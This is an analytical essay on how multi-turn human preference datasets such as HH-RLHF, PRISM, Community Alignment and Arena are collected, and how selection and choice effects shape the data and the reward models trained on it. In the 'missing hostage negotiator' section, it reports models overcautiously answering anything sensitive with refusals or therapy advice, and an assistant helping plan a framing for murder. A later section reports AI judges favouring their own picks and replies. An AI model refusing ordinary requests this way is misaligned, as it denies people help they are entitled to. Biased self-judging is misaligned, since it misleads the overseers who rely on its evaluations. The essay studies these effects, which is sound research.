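In HH-RLHF, the reply a worker picks becomes part of the history for the next comparison, so workers' early preferences determine which situations the later comparisons cover. Making those picks may also change how a worker judges the next pair. OpenAssistant's volunteers appear to rank replies only after a tree has stopped growing, so their rankings don't decide which conversations exist.

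### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose every reply is either good or poor with equal chance, whatever came before it. A quarter of all pairs then contain two good replies, a quarter contain two poor ones, and half contain one of each. Suppose also that raters pick the good reply in a mixed pair 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a lead of 1 point. The chance that a conversation continues from a good reply is

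0.25 + 0.5 × 0.73 ≈ 0.62

and the chance that it continues from a poor one is about 0.38. After three turns, only about 6% of histories contain nothing but poor replies. If a coin toss had decided which reply to continue from, the figure would be 12.5%. The effect depends on how reliably raters spot the better reply:

| Good reply picked in a mixed pair | Conversation continues from a good reply | Only good replies after three turns | Only poor replies after three turns |
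|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 63% | 57% | 18% | 8% |
| 73% | 62% | 23% | 6% |
| 100% | 75% | 42% | 2% |

Of 1,000 conversations that reach a fourth turn, about 57 would show what raters want after three poor replies, compared with 125 if replies were picked by coin toss. The relative gap widens as conversations get longer. After six turns, histories with only poor replies make up 0.3% of the data instead of 1.6%. These are the conversations in which an assistant most needs guidance on whether to revise its last draft, start again or ask what it has misunderstood.

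Red-team workers pick the worse reply, so the columns swap places. If they pick the more harmful reply in 73% of mixed pairs, about 23% of three-turn histories contain only harmful replies and 6% contain only harmless ones.

### Upward and downward drift

In this simple model the histories become unrepresentative, but the new replies are as good at turn four as at turn one. Real replies depend on what came before. Suppose that 80% of replies are good after a good reply, but only 20% after a poor one. The picks then change the quality of the replies that workers see later:

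| Turn | Good replies offered, worker picks the better | Good replies offered, coin toss | Good replies offered, worker picks the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| 3 | 59% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Bai and colleagues describe both tendencies in HH-RLHF, upward for helpfulness conversations and downward for red-team ones, but they give no figures for individual turns. Other factors may have worked against the upward drift. For example, a user who gets a good letter at once has no reason to continue, so the conversations that reach a fourth turn may include a disproportionate number of difficult ones.

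In the rejection sampling batch, two rounds of selection shaped each history, one by the reward model and one by the worker.

### The missing hostage negotiator

The downward drift caused trouble in training. Early in the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive. For example, if a user expressed any displeasure, the models would strongly recommend therapy and professional help.

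The HH-RLHF paper concludes that its models were trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-team prompt. A model only has to recognize harmful requests to know when to give that reply, whereas being helpful is harder to learn. One model's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the original data, while its helpfulness scores were well inside the range.

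Collecting more red-team comparisons would not necessarily have helped. If a flat refusal counts as the least harmful reply, a model quickly learns to refuse and then has little left to improve. The researchers instead wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it.

The models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like beyond the first turn, because workers had continued each conversation from the more harmful reply. The comparisons discouraged bad replies without providing good ones to imitate. The first turn is an exception because nobody has picked a reply yet. By the second turn, the assistant may already have helped with a harmful request, as in the record where it had suggested what type of person to frame for murder. The best reply there is to stop helping, which is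 a different skill from keeping someone talking after a refusal.

A rough calculation shows how rare the useful histories could be. Suppose 5% of the replies to harmful requests are skillful attempts at persuasion, and workers identify the more harmful reply in 73% of mixed pairs. The table gives the number of conversations in which both of the first two replies in the history are skillful:

| Rule for continuing | Per 10,000 conversations |
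|---|---|
| From the more harmful reply | 8 |
| By coin toss | 25 |
| From the less harmful reply | 52 |

The red-team part of HH-RLHF has perhaps 11,000 conversations, so under these assumptions, about nine of them would contain a negotiation that had lasted two turns.

Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Their longer-term remedy was to have workers continue from the better reply.

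In early versions of the experiment, workers were supposed to provoke harmful behavior while picking the least harmful reply. This confused some workers and often led to errors in the data, so the researchers concluded that they would need clearer instructions. An interface could also separate the two tasks by asking which reply is more harmful and then continuing the conversation from the other one. Workers would still try to provoke harmful behavior, but would no longer have to favor the less harmful reply.

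### Histories without a human pick

An assistant usually gives one reply, and the conversation continues from it whether or not the user likes it. In training, Bai and colleagues had their models write new replies to 137,000 prompts from the dataset. Where these prompts include earlier turns, the assistant's replies in them are ones that workers had picked, most of them written by other models. The researchers added 369,000 prompts that a language model had written after seeing about ten human queries. If most of these were opening messages, they added variety mainly to first turns.

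In the example of the letter to a sister, the model would practice replying after draft A, which a worker chose over question B. Once deployed, it has to continue from whatever it wrote, including drafts that a worker would have rejected.

Deployment may not always be harder than training. If the deployed model were no better than the one that supplied the data, 12.5% of its three-turn histories would contain only poor replies, about twice the share in training. But if training raised its share of good replies to 70%, the figure would fall below 3%. Its histories would then be better than those it was trained on, although its remaining mistakes might be of a kind the older models never made.

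The mismatch is larger for harmful requests. A model that has learned to refuse will often face users who argue with its refusals. In the red-team data, however, workers tend to choose the more harmful reply when one is available, which keeps refusals out of the conversation history. The model is therefore trained more often to recover after helping with a harmful request than to maintain a refusal.

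Some training methods reduce the mismatch by having the model write the earlier replies itself, and a dataset can do something similar. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) takes existing multi-turn conversations, generates new assistant replies for the intermediate turns and has people compare only the final replies, so raters' choices don't determine the earlier turns. However, the users' messages come from the original conversations and may not fit the new replies. For example, a user might correct an apology that no longer appears.

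### Whether choosing changes the chooser

The worker who makes the second comparison has already picked draft A and written a correction to it. This may have led them to favor draft A, and so to prefer a repaired version of it to a fresh start that would suit the sister better.

Psychologists have studied this possibility since 1956, when Brehm introduced the *free-choice experiment*. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank the set again. Typically, the chosen item moves up and the rejected one moves down. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. On this account, people feel uneasy about the good points of what they gave up, so they come to like it less.

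Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody changes their mind. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives the researcher extra information about what the person already liked. Suppose 100 people give replies A and B the same rating, but half really prefer A by a point and half prefer B by a point. Each picks the reply they prefer 73% of the time. If a second rating shows their real opinions, 73 people will rate their pick a point higher than the other reply and 27 will rate it a point lower. The chosen reply then gains an average of 0.46 points on the rejected one, even though no one's opinion changed.

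To test this, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice before the second ranking and half after it. Among students who chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 ranks. Among those who chose afterward, the prints they would later choose and reject had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 ranks, and the difference between the groups was not significant. In a second study, 100 students were told they would receive the print they picked. The prints moved apart by 1.94 ranks in the group that chose before the second ranking and 0.94 in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

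The critique applies even more directly to chains of choices. Chen and Risen discuss an earlier experiment in which four-year-olds first chose between two stickers they had rated equally. They then chose between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But if a child prefers A to B, only three complete orders are possible:

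- A, B, C
- A, C, B
- C, A, B

C beats B in two of the three. If tastes are stable and ratings are slightly imprecise, we should therefore expect children to take B about a third of the time, not half.

A worker who picks a draft over a question, and later picks another draft over another question, may be trying to stay consistent with the first choice or may simply prefer drafts. These explanations can't be separated using the HH-RLHF transcripts, however many conversations show the pattern.

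In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later found that the theorem behind the critique is wrong as stated, though part of it can be recovered. The results with the art prints don't depend on the theorem. People who judge AI replies also show the inconsistency that the argument depends on. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons.

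Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that some of this inconsistency was systematic in two datasets. When they left out the least consistent raters, the majority's judgment of harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

### Evidence since the critique

Better-controlled experiments suggest that choosing does change preferences somewhat. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies designed to avoid the problem, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no sign that selective publication explained it. One way to avoid the problem is a blind choice, which existing preferences cannot guide. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants rated vacation destinations before and after a blind choice, and their ratings still shifted.

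In a large preregistered experiment, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) found that taking or rejecting a lottery made almost no difference to whether people chose it later. Participants first chose between a target lottery and an alternative that was plainly better or plainly worse. The experiment randomly assigned the alternative, so chance determined whether a sensible participant would take the target. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

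The two results are compatible because the first choice between lotteries was easy and involved no sacrifice, while dissonance is supposed to come from giving something up. A worker who picks a complete letter over a sensible question does give something up, and the options are much vaguer than sums of money. So the positive results are more relevant to HH-RLHF, though we can't estimate the size of the effect in a conversation from studies of prints and vacations.

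The closest experiment with preference annotators is Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. In four of each person's comparisons, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of cases. One participant picked a reply that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the switched reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

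People can evidently defend a reply because they believe they picked it. But someone who doesn't notice that their pick was switched may not have been very attached to it. Some participants probably noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the switches. Participants were reading other people's conversations, whereas an HH-RLHF worker has to answer the picked reply and is more likely to remember it. Wu did not ask anyone to rate the replies again, so the experiment doesn't show whether picking a reply makes a rater like it more.

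### AI raters and their earlier answers

Researchers can hide an earlier answer completely from an AI rater, which is impossible with a person. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked language models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then let them answer again. Across conditions with different advice, a version of Google's Gemma 3 changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it got no advice.

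In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems acting as evaluators favored options they had chosen. The bias grew when the systems had the impression of being in control, and may be weaker in larger models.

An AI rater can be misled about which reply it picked earlier. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When only a label remained, six models still caught nearly all the false statements, but DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of them, up from 1.5%.

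A longer conversation doesn't necessarily make an AI judge more biased. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical conversations, including their own. They favored their own, but this bias did not change consistently between two and eight turns. The experiment measured bias toward replies the judges wrote, which is different from bias toward replies they picked.

Apparently nobody published a direct test in 2025 or 2026 of whether picking a reply makes a human preference annotator rate it higher later in the same conversation. The blind choices and hidden answers in these experiments suggest how to design one. In a study that continues each conversation from a randomly chosen reply, annotators would also rate both replies before picking one and again at the end. Comparing annotators who picked reply A and continued from it with those who picked A but continued from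 reply B would show the effect of continuing from a reply, because both groups made the same pick. To isolate the effect of picking, another group would pick only after the second rating, as in the study of art prints.

Even a small effect would matter for training. Suppose a worker's loyalty to draft A adds 0.2 points to any later reply that keeps A's wording. Between two otherwise equal replies, the worker would then pick the one with A's wording 55% of the time. This bonus applies to only one of the two sibling replies, so it doesn't cancel as a history offset does. The reward model would learn to favor replies that stick to the assistant's earlier draft, even for users who never picked that draft.

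## Other ways of collecting preferences over several turns

Several other projects have collected judgments during conversations with AI models, but changed the rating procedure. Some used ratings instead of picks, some showed the same replies to many people, and some ran two conversations at once. Each change affects what researchers can learn from a divergence, though nobody made these changes for that purpose.

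### Ratings instead of picks

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues) describes 8,011 conversations that about 1,400 people held with 21 language models. A participant writes an opening message, and up to four models answer it. The participant rates each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stores the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hides the number so that participants don't anchor on earlier scores. The highest-rated model continues the conversation. It writes two replies at each later turn, and the participant rates both.

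A developer can turn ratings into a ranking, but not a ranking into ratings. Ratings also show how strong a preference was and whether the better of two replies was any good, neither of which HH-RLHF keeps.

Ratings might also seem to make replies from different turns comparable. Suppose the user in the letter example rates draft A 70 and question B 55, then, after the correction, rates the second draft 80 and the version with the warmer ending 78. Preference pairs would record only which reply won at each turn, but with ratings we also have a 10-point difference between the second draft and the first.

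That gap is meaningful only if the user applied the same standard both times. A user who has just received a useless draft might rate the next reply more generously, for example by 15 points. Both replies to the correction would gain the same 15 points, so the difference between them would not reveal the change. The history offset, which cancels in every preference pair, can therefore reappear in the ratings as a shift in the user's standards.

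PRISM's procedure adds another complication because the conversation continues with whichever of up to four models got the highest rating. Suppose four replies are equally good, but each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average. That model's later replies would tend to get lower ratings even if their quality never changed, and a researcher could mistake the drop for the conversation getting worse.

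Evidence from other projects suggests that people's standards change over time. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day they were collected. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Considering only models that had not changed, they found that the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. It rose among returning voters too, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of it. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so people became harder to satisfy without changing which model they preferred.

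This drift took months, far longer than the minutes a conversation takes. Chen and colleagues also found that voters did not become harsher after seeing a strong model in the previous comparison. That is mildly reassuring for ratings within a conversation, but a draft that misunderstands a family quarrel may affect a user's mood more than an unrelated comparison does. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using votes on other unchanged models as a reference. A conversation study could do something similar by having participants rate the same unrelated reply early and late in the conversation.

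At the end of a PRISM conversation, participants also rate how much qualities such as good writing mattered in their choice of model at the first turn. They have seen the later turns by then, which may affect their ratings. They also describe in their own words what was good or bad about the conversation and what an ideal one would have looked like. These comments concern only the conversation that took place, because the models that lost at the first turn never reply again.

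### Many people at the same divergence

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset from researchers at Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in five countries. An annotator picks one of four replies at each of two to four turns. The opening message comes either from a prepared list or from the annotator, who writes all the later messages. The conversation presumably continues from the picked reply, as in HH-RLHF.

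For 2,582 opening prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same set of replies, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one judgment per prompt. With ten judgments, a researcher can start to distinguish a preference that most people share from one person's taste, but the estimate is still rough. If 73% of all annotators would prefer draft A to question B, the share in a sample of ten would typically be off by about 14 percentage points.

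The overlap also helps with missing continuations. When ten people choose among four replies, some will probably continue from a reply that others rejected. If the four replies were equally popular, all four would be continued at least once in about 78% of such groups. This gives several branches from one divergence, which HH-RLHF almost never has. But the annotators choose their own branches, so those who continue from a reply that asks a question may differ from those who continue from a reply that gives a draft. The overlap ends after the first turn, because each annotator then writes a different message.

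Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. A comment such as "it should have asked me first" would suggest that the annotator was thinking about later turns, but it would not show how the conversation would have gone after the annotator answered the question.

A more basic problem is that people can only choose among the replies they are offered. If an assistant responds to the request for a letter with a draft 95% of the time and with a question 5% of the time, fewer than 10% of its pairs will contain one of each. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem with values, and found that when models generated four replies independently, an average of only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When they used a single prompt to request four replies with diverse values, this rose to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method, with one ordinary reply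 added at the first turn.

After the first turn in PRISM, both replies come from the same model. Kirk and colleagues report that these replies are more alike than replies from different models, and that their ratings are closer together. A later choice may therefore be between two versions of the same approach.

### What it means for a model to win

Researchers also use conversations to find out which of two models is better. In the tests that Bai and colleagues ran with HH-RLHF's interface, a worker chats with both models at once. Each model writes one reply at every turn, the worker picks one, and both models then continue from the pick. The researchers convert the share of picks that each model wins into Elo scores, a rating system from chess:

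chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A lead of 174 Elo points gives a 73% chance of winning, the same as a 1-point lead in a reward model's scores. The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale.

A model wins a turn in this test by writing the preferred reply to a history that its opponent may have partly written. Suppose one model always drafts and the other always asks first. The worker picks the question and explains the quarrel, and then both models write a letter. If the drafting model writes the better letter, it wins that turn using information that only its opponent had asked for. If the worker picks the draft instead, the model that asks questions has to fix a letter it would never have written. Good replies from one model can help the other and bad ones can hurt it, so the share of turns won doesn't show how either would do alone.

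In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor sends a message to two anonymous models and can keep chatting until a winner is clear. Both models receive the same user messages, but each continues from its own earlier replies. The visitor then votes for one model, calls a tie or says that both are bad. A win after several turns therefore comes close to a comparison of whole conversations.

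Sending the same message to both models works well for the letter. The user can write that the sister said the harsh words, which corrects draft A and answers question B. But a request to shorten the draft's second paragraph would not fit the conversation with the model that only asked a question. The user has also read both replies, so details that the draft prompted them to mention also reach the model that asked the question.

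Most votes, however, follow only one message. Comparisons averaged 1.3 turns in January 2024, so at most about 30% of them can have gone beyond the first turn. The longer ones are not a random sample, because visitors were encouraged to continue when they couldn't decide.

### Arena's newer rules

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and then Arena. A new interface, launched in May 2025, let visitors continue a conversation after voting. According to LMArena (2025), two new models then take over, and both receive the winning reply as part of their history. If the visitor votes for a tie or rates both replies as bad, each new model instead receives the last reply from its own side. This combines the two kinds of test, because each model has its own history until the vote, and a decisive vote starts the next comparison from a shared one.

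The rule for ties is especially useful for studying divergences. If a visitor rates a draft from side A and a question from side B as equally good and keeps chatting, both replies get a continuation, and the next vote compares the results. HH-RLHF leaves out these close decisions. One vote wouldn't show whether the earlier reply or the new model made the difference. But over many ties, with models randomly assigned to sides, a researcher could check whether questions or drafts tend to give the next model a better start. The user's next message would still have to work as a response to both the draft and the question.

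LMArena released 140,000 of these votes in 2025, along with the conversations. Each record includes a session identifier and its position in the session, so researchers can rebuild a chain of choices without the text matching that HH-RLHF requires. About 70% of the votes LMArena analyzed were the first in their session, and one session had 118 votes. Researchers are unlikely to find several people at the same divergence, though, because visitors write their own messages. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, hardly any prompt appears with more than one pair of models.

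The records also suggest that a model's chance of winning depends on which model wrote the earlier replies. Google's Gemini models won less often in later votes than in first votes. For two Gemini models that LMArena examined closely, the decline was smaller when the preceding reply came from another Gemini model. One version of Anthropic's Claude did better in later votes, and results for OpenAI's models varied. But conversations that continue past a first vote may differ in subject from those that stop, and a conversation in which a Gemini reply has already won may be one that suited Gemini anyway. Even so, the pattern is a reason to be careful with any test in which models continue from each other's replies.

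Arena's current rules are similar. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, the same two models answer follow-up messages until the visitor votes, and then new models replace them. But earlier context may not carry over between pairs of models, according to Arena's *FAQ*, so newer records may not follow the 2025 rule exactly.

The public can see only a small part of the data. In a since-replaced version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share every vote behind its public ranking from July 2025, but only some of the messages and replies. According to the current FAQ, Arena does not release full conversation logs. The 2025 release equals less than 0.2% of the more than 82 million votes Arena had collected by June 2026.

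### Judging turns and judging conversations

Differences between results from Arena and HH-RLHF may not come from the way people vote, because the users differ too. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It correctly identified 86% of the HH-RLHF conversations, compared with the 14% expected from guessing.

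Smith and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by using the same chatbots with several evaluation methods. Besides comparing choices between replies with choices between complete conversations, they had people chat with one bot and rate it afterward. Every chat lasted six turns and began with "Hi!". The table shows how often the same 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot beat each of three others:

| What the other chatbot lacked | Question | Picks between replies | Picks between conversations | Ratings after a chat |
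|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on dialogue | Which is preferable? | 80% | 70% | 71% |
| Training on dialogue | Which sounds more human? | 81% | 54% | 73% |
| A minimum reply length | Which is preferable? | 63% | 77% | 58% |
| A minimum reply length | Which sounds more human? | 63% | 77% | 59% |
| Size | Which is preferable? | 48% | 56% | 60% |
| Size | Which sounds more human? | 51% | 61% | 66% |

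For the last column, the researchers repeatedly drew ratings of both chatbots and counted how often the first scored higher.

The methods disagree most about how human the chatbot without dialogue training sounded. Smith and colleagues suspect that its odd replies were obvious to people chatting with it but easier to miss in a transcript. The ratings fit this explanation, because people who had taken part in the chats noticed the difference even when they judged the whole chat. So at least some of the gap between the first two methods may come from taking part rather than from judging one reply at a time.

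Readers who saw two conversations side by side favored longer replies much more often than people who rated one chatbot at a time did. The side-by-side layout probably affected this preference more than whether people judged a turn or a whole conversation.

The larger chatbot did much worse than the smaller one on the first turn, perhaps because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Excluding that turn raised its share of preferred replies from 48% to 52%. A preference between greetings may have little to do with how the rest of a conversation goes.

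The experiment compared only three pairs of chatbots, and each method was the most sensitive for one pair, so the experiment couldn't establish which method is best in general. Smith and colleagues hoped for a method that would measure individual turns and still produce an overall judgment. PRISM partly does this by collecting a rating for each reply and a written comment on the whole conversation. Arena's longer comparisons collect an overall vote but no separate judgment of the early replies.

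### The cost of following both replies

A study could have the same user continue the conversation from each reply, in random order, to learn what each one leads to, as in a crossover trial. In the letter example, the user would pick between draft A and question B, then finish one conversation from the draft and another from the question.

A study could also let the user finish the conversation as usual, then rewind to an earlier point and have the user continue from the rejected reply. This works with an existing chat interface, but the rejected reply always comes second, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of practice. If users decided where to rewind, they would probably return to choices they regret, while choosing the point at random would represent the whole conversation more fairly.

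Following every reply at every turn quickly becomes too expensive. With two replies at each of four turns, a chain needs 4 × 2 = 8 replies, while a full tree needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30. The table also counts the messages that users have to write, which are likely to cost more than the model's replies:

| Design for four turns | Model replies | User messages | Complete pairs of siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
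| Chain, as in HH-RLHF | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| One fork at the first turn, then one reply per turn | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| One fork at the first turn, then two replies per turn | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Full tree | 30 | 15 | 15 |

A single fork can use as few replies as a chain because it leaves out the later comparisons. A later fork needs even fewer. Rewinding to the third turn adds only one user message. For ten turns, a chain needs 20 replies and a full tree needs 2,046. With four replies per turn, as in Community Alignment, even a four-turn tree needs 340. Keeping only a few replies at each turn, as InterMT does, limits this growth.

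Continuing from a randomly chosen reply takes no more work per conversation than a chain, but it may require many more conversations. Suppose draft A leads to a letter that fits for 50% of users, and question B leads to one that fits for 65%. A study with random continuation would need about 340 users, who write about 1,360 messages in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

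If each user tries both branches, most users may get the same result twice. Suppose 20% get a letter that fits only in the question branch, and 5% get one that fits only in the draft branch. The study would then need about 85 users, who would write about 600 messages. If a user's two results are unrelated, it would need about 170 users and 1,200 messages, which loses most of the reduction in messages. Both estimates ignore any effect of doing the task twice.

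Users who have finished both branches can also make one more judgment and say which conversation they would rather have had. Otherwise, readers can compare the transcripts. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, workers averaged just over a minute per pair. But a reader doesn't have to explain a quarrel twice or live with the letter, so their preference may differ from the user's. A full four-turn tree would produce 16 complete conversations and 120 possible pairs, which is another reason to fork only once.

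The table below compares these designs on the three questions about a divergence:

| Design | Which reply looked better? | Which reply led to the better conversation? | Which whole conversation would the rater rather have had? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Yes, except for the weakest preferences | No | No |
| Elo tests with a shared history | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAssistant | Yes, from several rankers | Partly, through quality labels on later replies | No |
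| PRISM | Yes, with strength of preference | No | No, only comments on the conversation that happened |
| Community Alignment | Yes, sometimes from ten or more people | Partly, at shared openings, but annotators choose their branch | No |
| Arena, vote after one message | Yes | No | No |
| Arena, vote after several messages | No separate judgment of early replies | Partly, because both sides continue with the same user messages | Approximately |
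| Random continuation | Yes | Yes, on average, if someone scores the outcomes | No |
| Same user continues both branches | Yes | Yes, apart from effects of order, if someone scores the outcomes | Yes, with one more comparison |
| Rewinding to a rejected reply | Yes | Partly, because the rejected reply always comes second | Yes, with the same caution about order |
| Readers compare finished conversations | No | Only if the conversations share an opening and someone scores the outcomes | Yes, for readers rather than users |

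## Reward models trained on last-turn and whole-conversation comparisons

Most multi-turn preference pairs, including those in HH-RLHF, contain two possible last replies to the same conversation history. If these pairs give reward models too little information, comparisons between longer branches should improve the models, or at least the assistants trained with them. Several groups have tested this since 2024. Real users are expensive, so the researchers nearly always had language models write the messages on the untaken branches, and often had them judge the results too.

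### Pairs that differ over several turns

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, describe a way to build pairs of conversations in which one is worse at every added turn:

1. Take a conversation from an existing dataset and keep its opening turns, up to a randomly chosen point. Two new conversations start from this shared history.
2. Have a language model play the user and write the next message, separately for each conversation.
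3. In the first conversation, have the model answer that message normally.
4. In the second, have it think up a related but different request and answer that one instead. Only the answer goes into the conversation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to five turns, then label the first conversation "chosen" and the second "rejected".

Suppose the user in the letter example asks for a shorter letter. In the first conversation the assistant shortens it, while in the second it might write a warmer letter of the same length. The user's next message in the second conversation then has to respond to a letter that is still too long.

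The two conversations soon have different histories, so these pairs can teach a reward model something about the history offset, which cancels when comparing replies to the same history. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote everything on the worse branch, playing both user and assistant, and its simulated user had no goal beyond what the history suggested. The labels come from how the pairs were built, since neither a person nor a model compared the finished conversations.

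Li and colleagues trained two reward models based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They trained one on the roughly 73,000 pairs in Skywork, a public dataset in which most pairs are single-turn or differ only at the last turn, and the other on the same pairs plus about 31,000 new ones. In the test, Gemini simulated a user who opened with one of 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. At each of three turns, an assistant generated two, four or eight candidate replies, and the conversation continued from the highest-scoring one. Gemini then compared the finished conversations.

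On both sets of prompts, Gemini more often picked the conversations guided by the reward model trained with the added pairs. The advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. On RewardBench, which mostly tests choices between single replies, the added pairs raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.2%. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 78.6% to 82.5%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.9% to 91.6%.

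The conversation test is biased toward the method. Gemini both wrote the added pairs and judged the outcome. It was told to pick the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the questions, and the rejected conversations were written so that the assistant fails to do this. RewardBench avoids this problem but has little to do with later turns.

It is also unclear whether the longer contrasts produced the gain. A third reward model, trained on 31,000 extra Gemini pairs that differ only at the last turn, would have separated the effect of longer contrasts from that of more data. Less repetition may also have helped the second model. The two models trained for the same number of steps, so the first went through its smaller dataset about 2.2 times and the second about 1.5 times.

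### Human judgments of turns and whole conversations

*InterMT* contains tree-shaped dialogues about text and images, with follow-up questions and answers written by models. A team of 30 full-time human workers scored each turn on four qualities, such as how well it fitted the earlier conversation, and chose the better of two turns. They then scored and compared complete conversations using five other qualities.

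The researchers trained models to predict these judgments with two versions of the Bradley–Terry penalty:

turn level: −log σ(r(h, a₁) − r(h, a₂))

conversation level: −log σ(r(q, c₁) − r(q, c₂))

At the turn level, the workers preferred reply a₁ to reply a₂ after the same history h. At the conversation level, they preferred conversation c₁ to c₂, which share only the opening question q and differ from the first reply onward. In the OpenAssistant tree for the letter, a conversation-level pair would consist of the conversation ending in A1 and the one ending in B1. OpenAssistant's volunteers never ranked that pair.

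The turn-level version worked better. Models trained directly on whole conversations often missed finer preferences, especially in long dialogues. Models trained at either level could also predict judgments at the other, though transfer from conversations to turns was easier than the reverse. *InterMT* explains this by suggesting that judgments of whole conversations reflect people's stable tastes, while judgments of turns depend more on context. Some of the transfer may have occurred simply because workers scored the turns first and based their judgments of the whole conversation on those scores, so the two sets of labels were not independent.

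In another test, the researchers trained on the first few turns and predicted preferences at later ones. Each additional training turn improved the predictions, but less so for turns further ahead. Early judgments therefore help predict later ones, at least when the same workers make both.

### Why the two results differ

*MUSIC* added whole-conversation pairs to a larger number of ordinary pairs, and its results seem to show that reward models need comparisons over several turns. *InterMT* compared training on one kind of pair with training on the other, and its results seem to show that reward models learn more from single turns. Both results could hold if whole-conversation pairs help when added to ordinary pairs but work poorly as a replacement for them.

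The pairs also differ in how consistently one conversation is better. Suppose a rater adds up the score differences over five turns. In a pair built by the *MUSIC* recipe, the better conversation might lead by 1 point at every turn, for a total of 5. The Bradley–Terry model gives it a 99% chance of being preferred. In a natural pair, one conversation might lead by 1 point at three turns and trail by 1 at two, for a total of 1 and a 73% chance. The natural pair's label is noisier, and it also gives credit to the two replies that were worse. Turn-level labels would assign credit to each reply separately.

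The studies also measured success differently: *InterMT* used human judgments, while the other study used an AI judge. *InterMT* is therefore better evidence about what people prefer, but because it mixes text and images, it is a less direct guide to text-only datasets such as HH-RLHF.

### How well AI judges match people

*InterMT* also tested six AI models as judges, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, they gave the same score as people 64% of the time for individual turns and 53% for whole conversations. Part of the gap comes from consistency between text and images, on which the models did worst at both levels. Without it, the averages are 71% and 63%.

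Even these figures overstate how well the models agree with people, because a judge can often match a human score by guessing a common one. When the models chose the better of two turns or conversations, they agreed with people only 50 to 55% of the time on average, and did no better on turns than on conversations. Human raters agreed with one another on at least 80% of judgments, so the task was not too subjective to judge consistently. Newer models may do better.

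*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on longer HH-RLHF conversations. It used GPT-4o to predict which final reply the worker had picked in helpfulness conversations with at least four user messages. GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times. It succeeded on 55.7% of the test pairs, where independent guesses would succeed on 25%. Three specialized reward models, which score each reply separately so order can't bias them, reached 63 to 69%.

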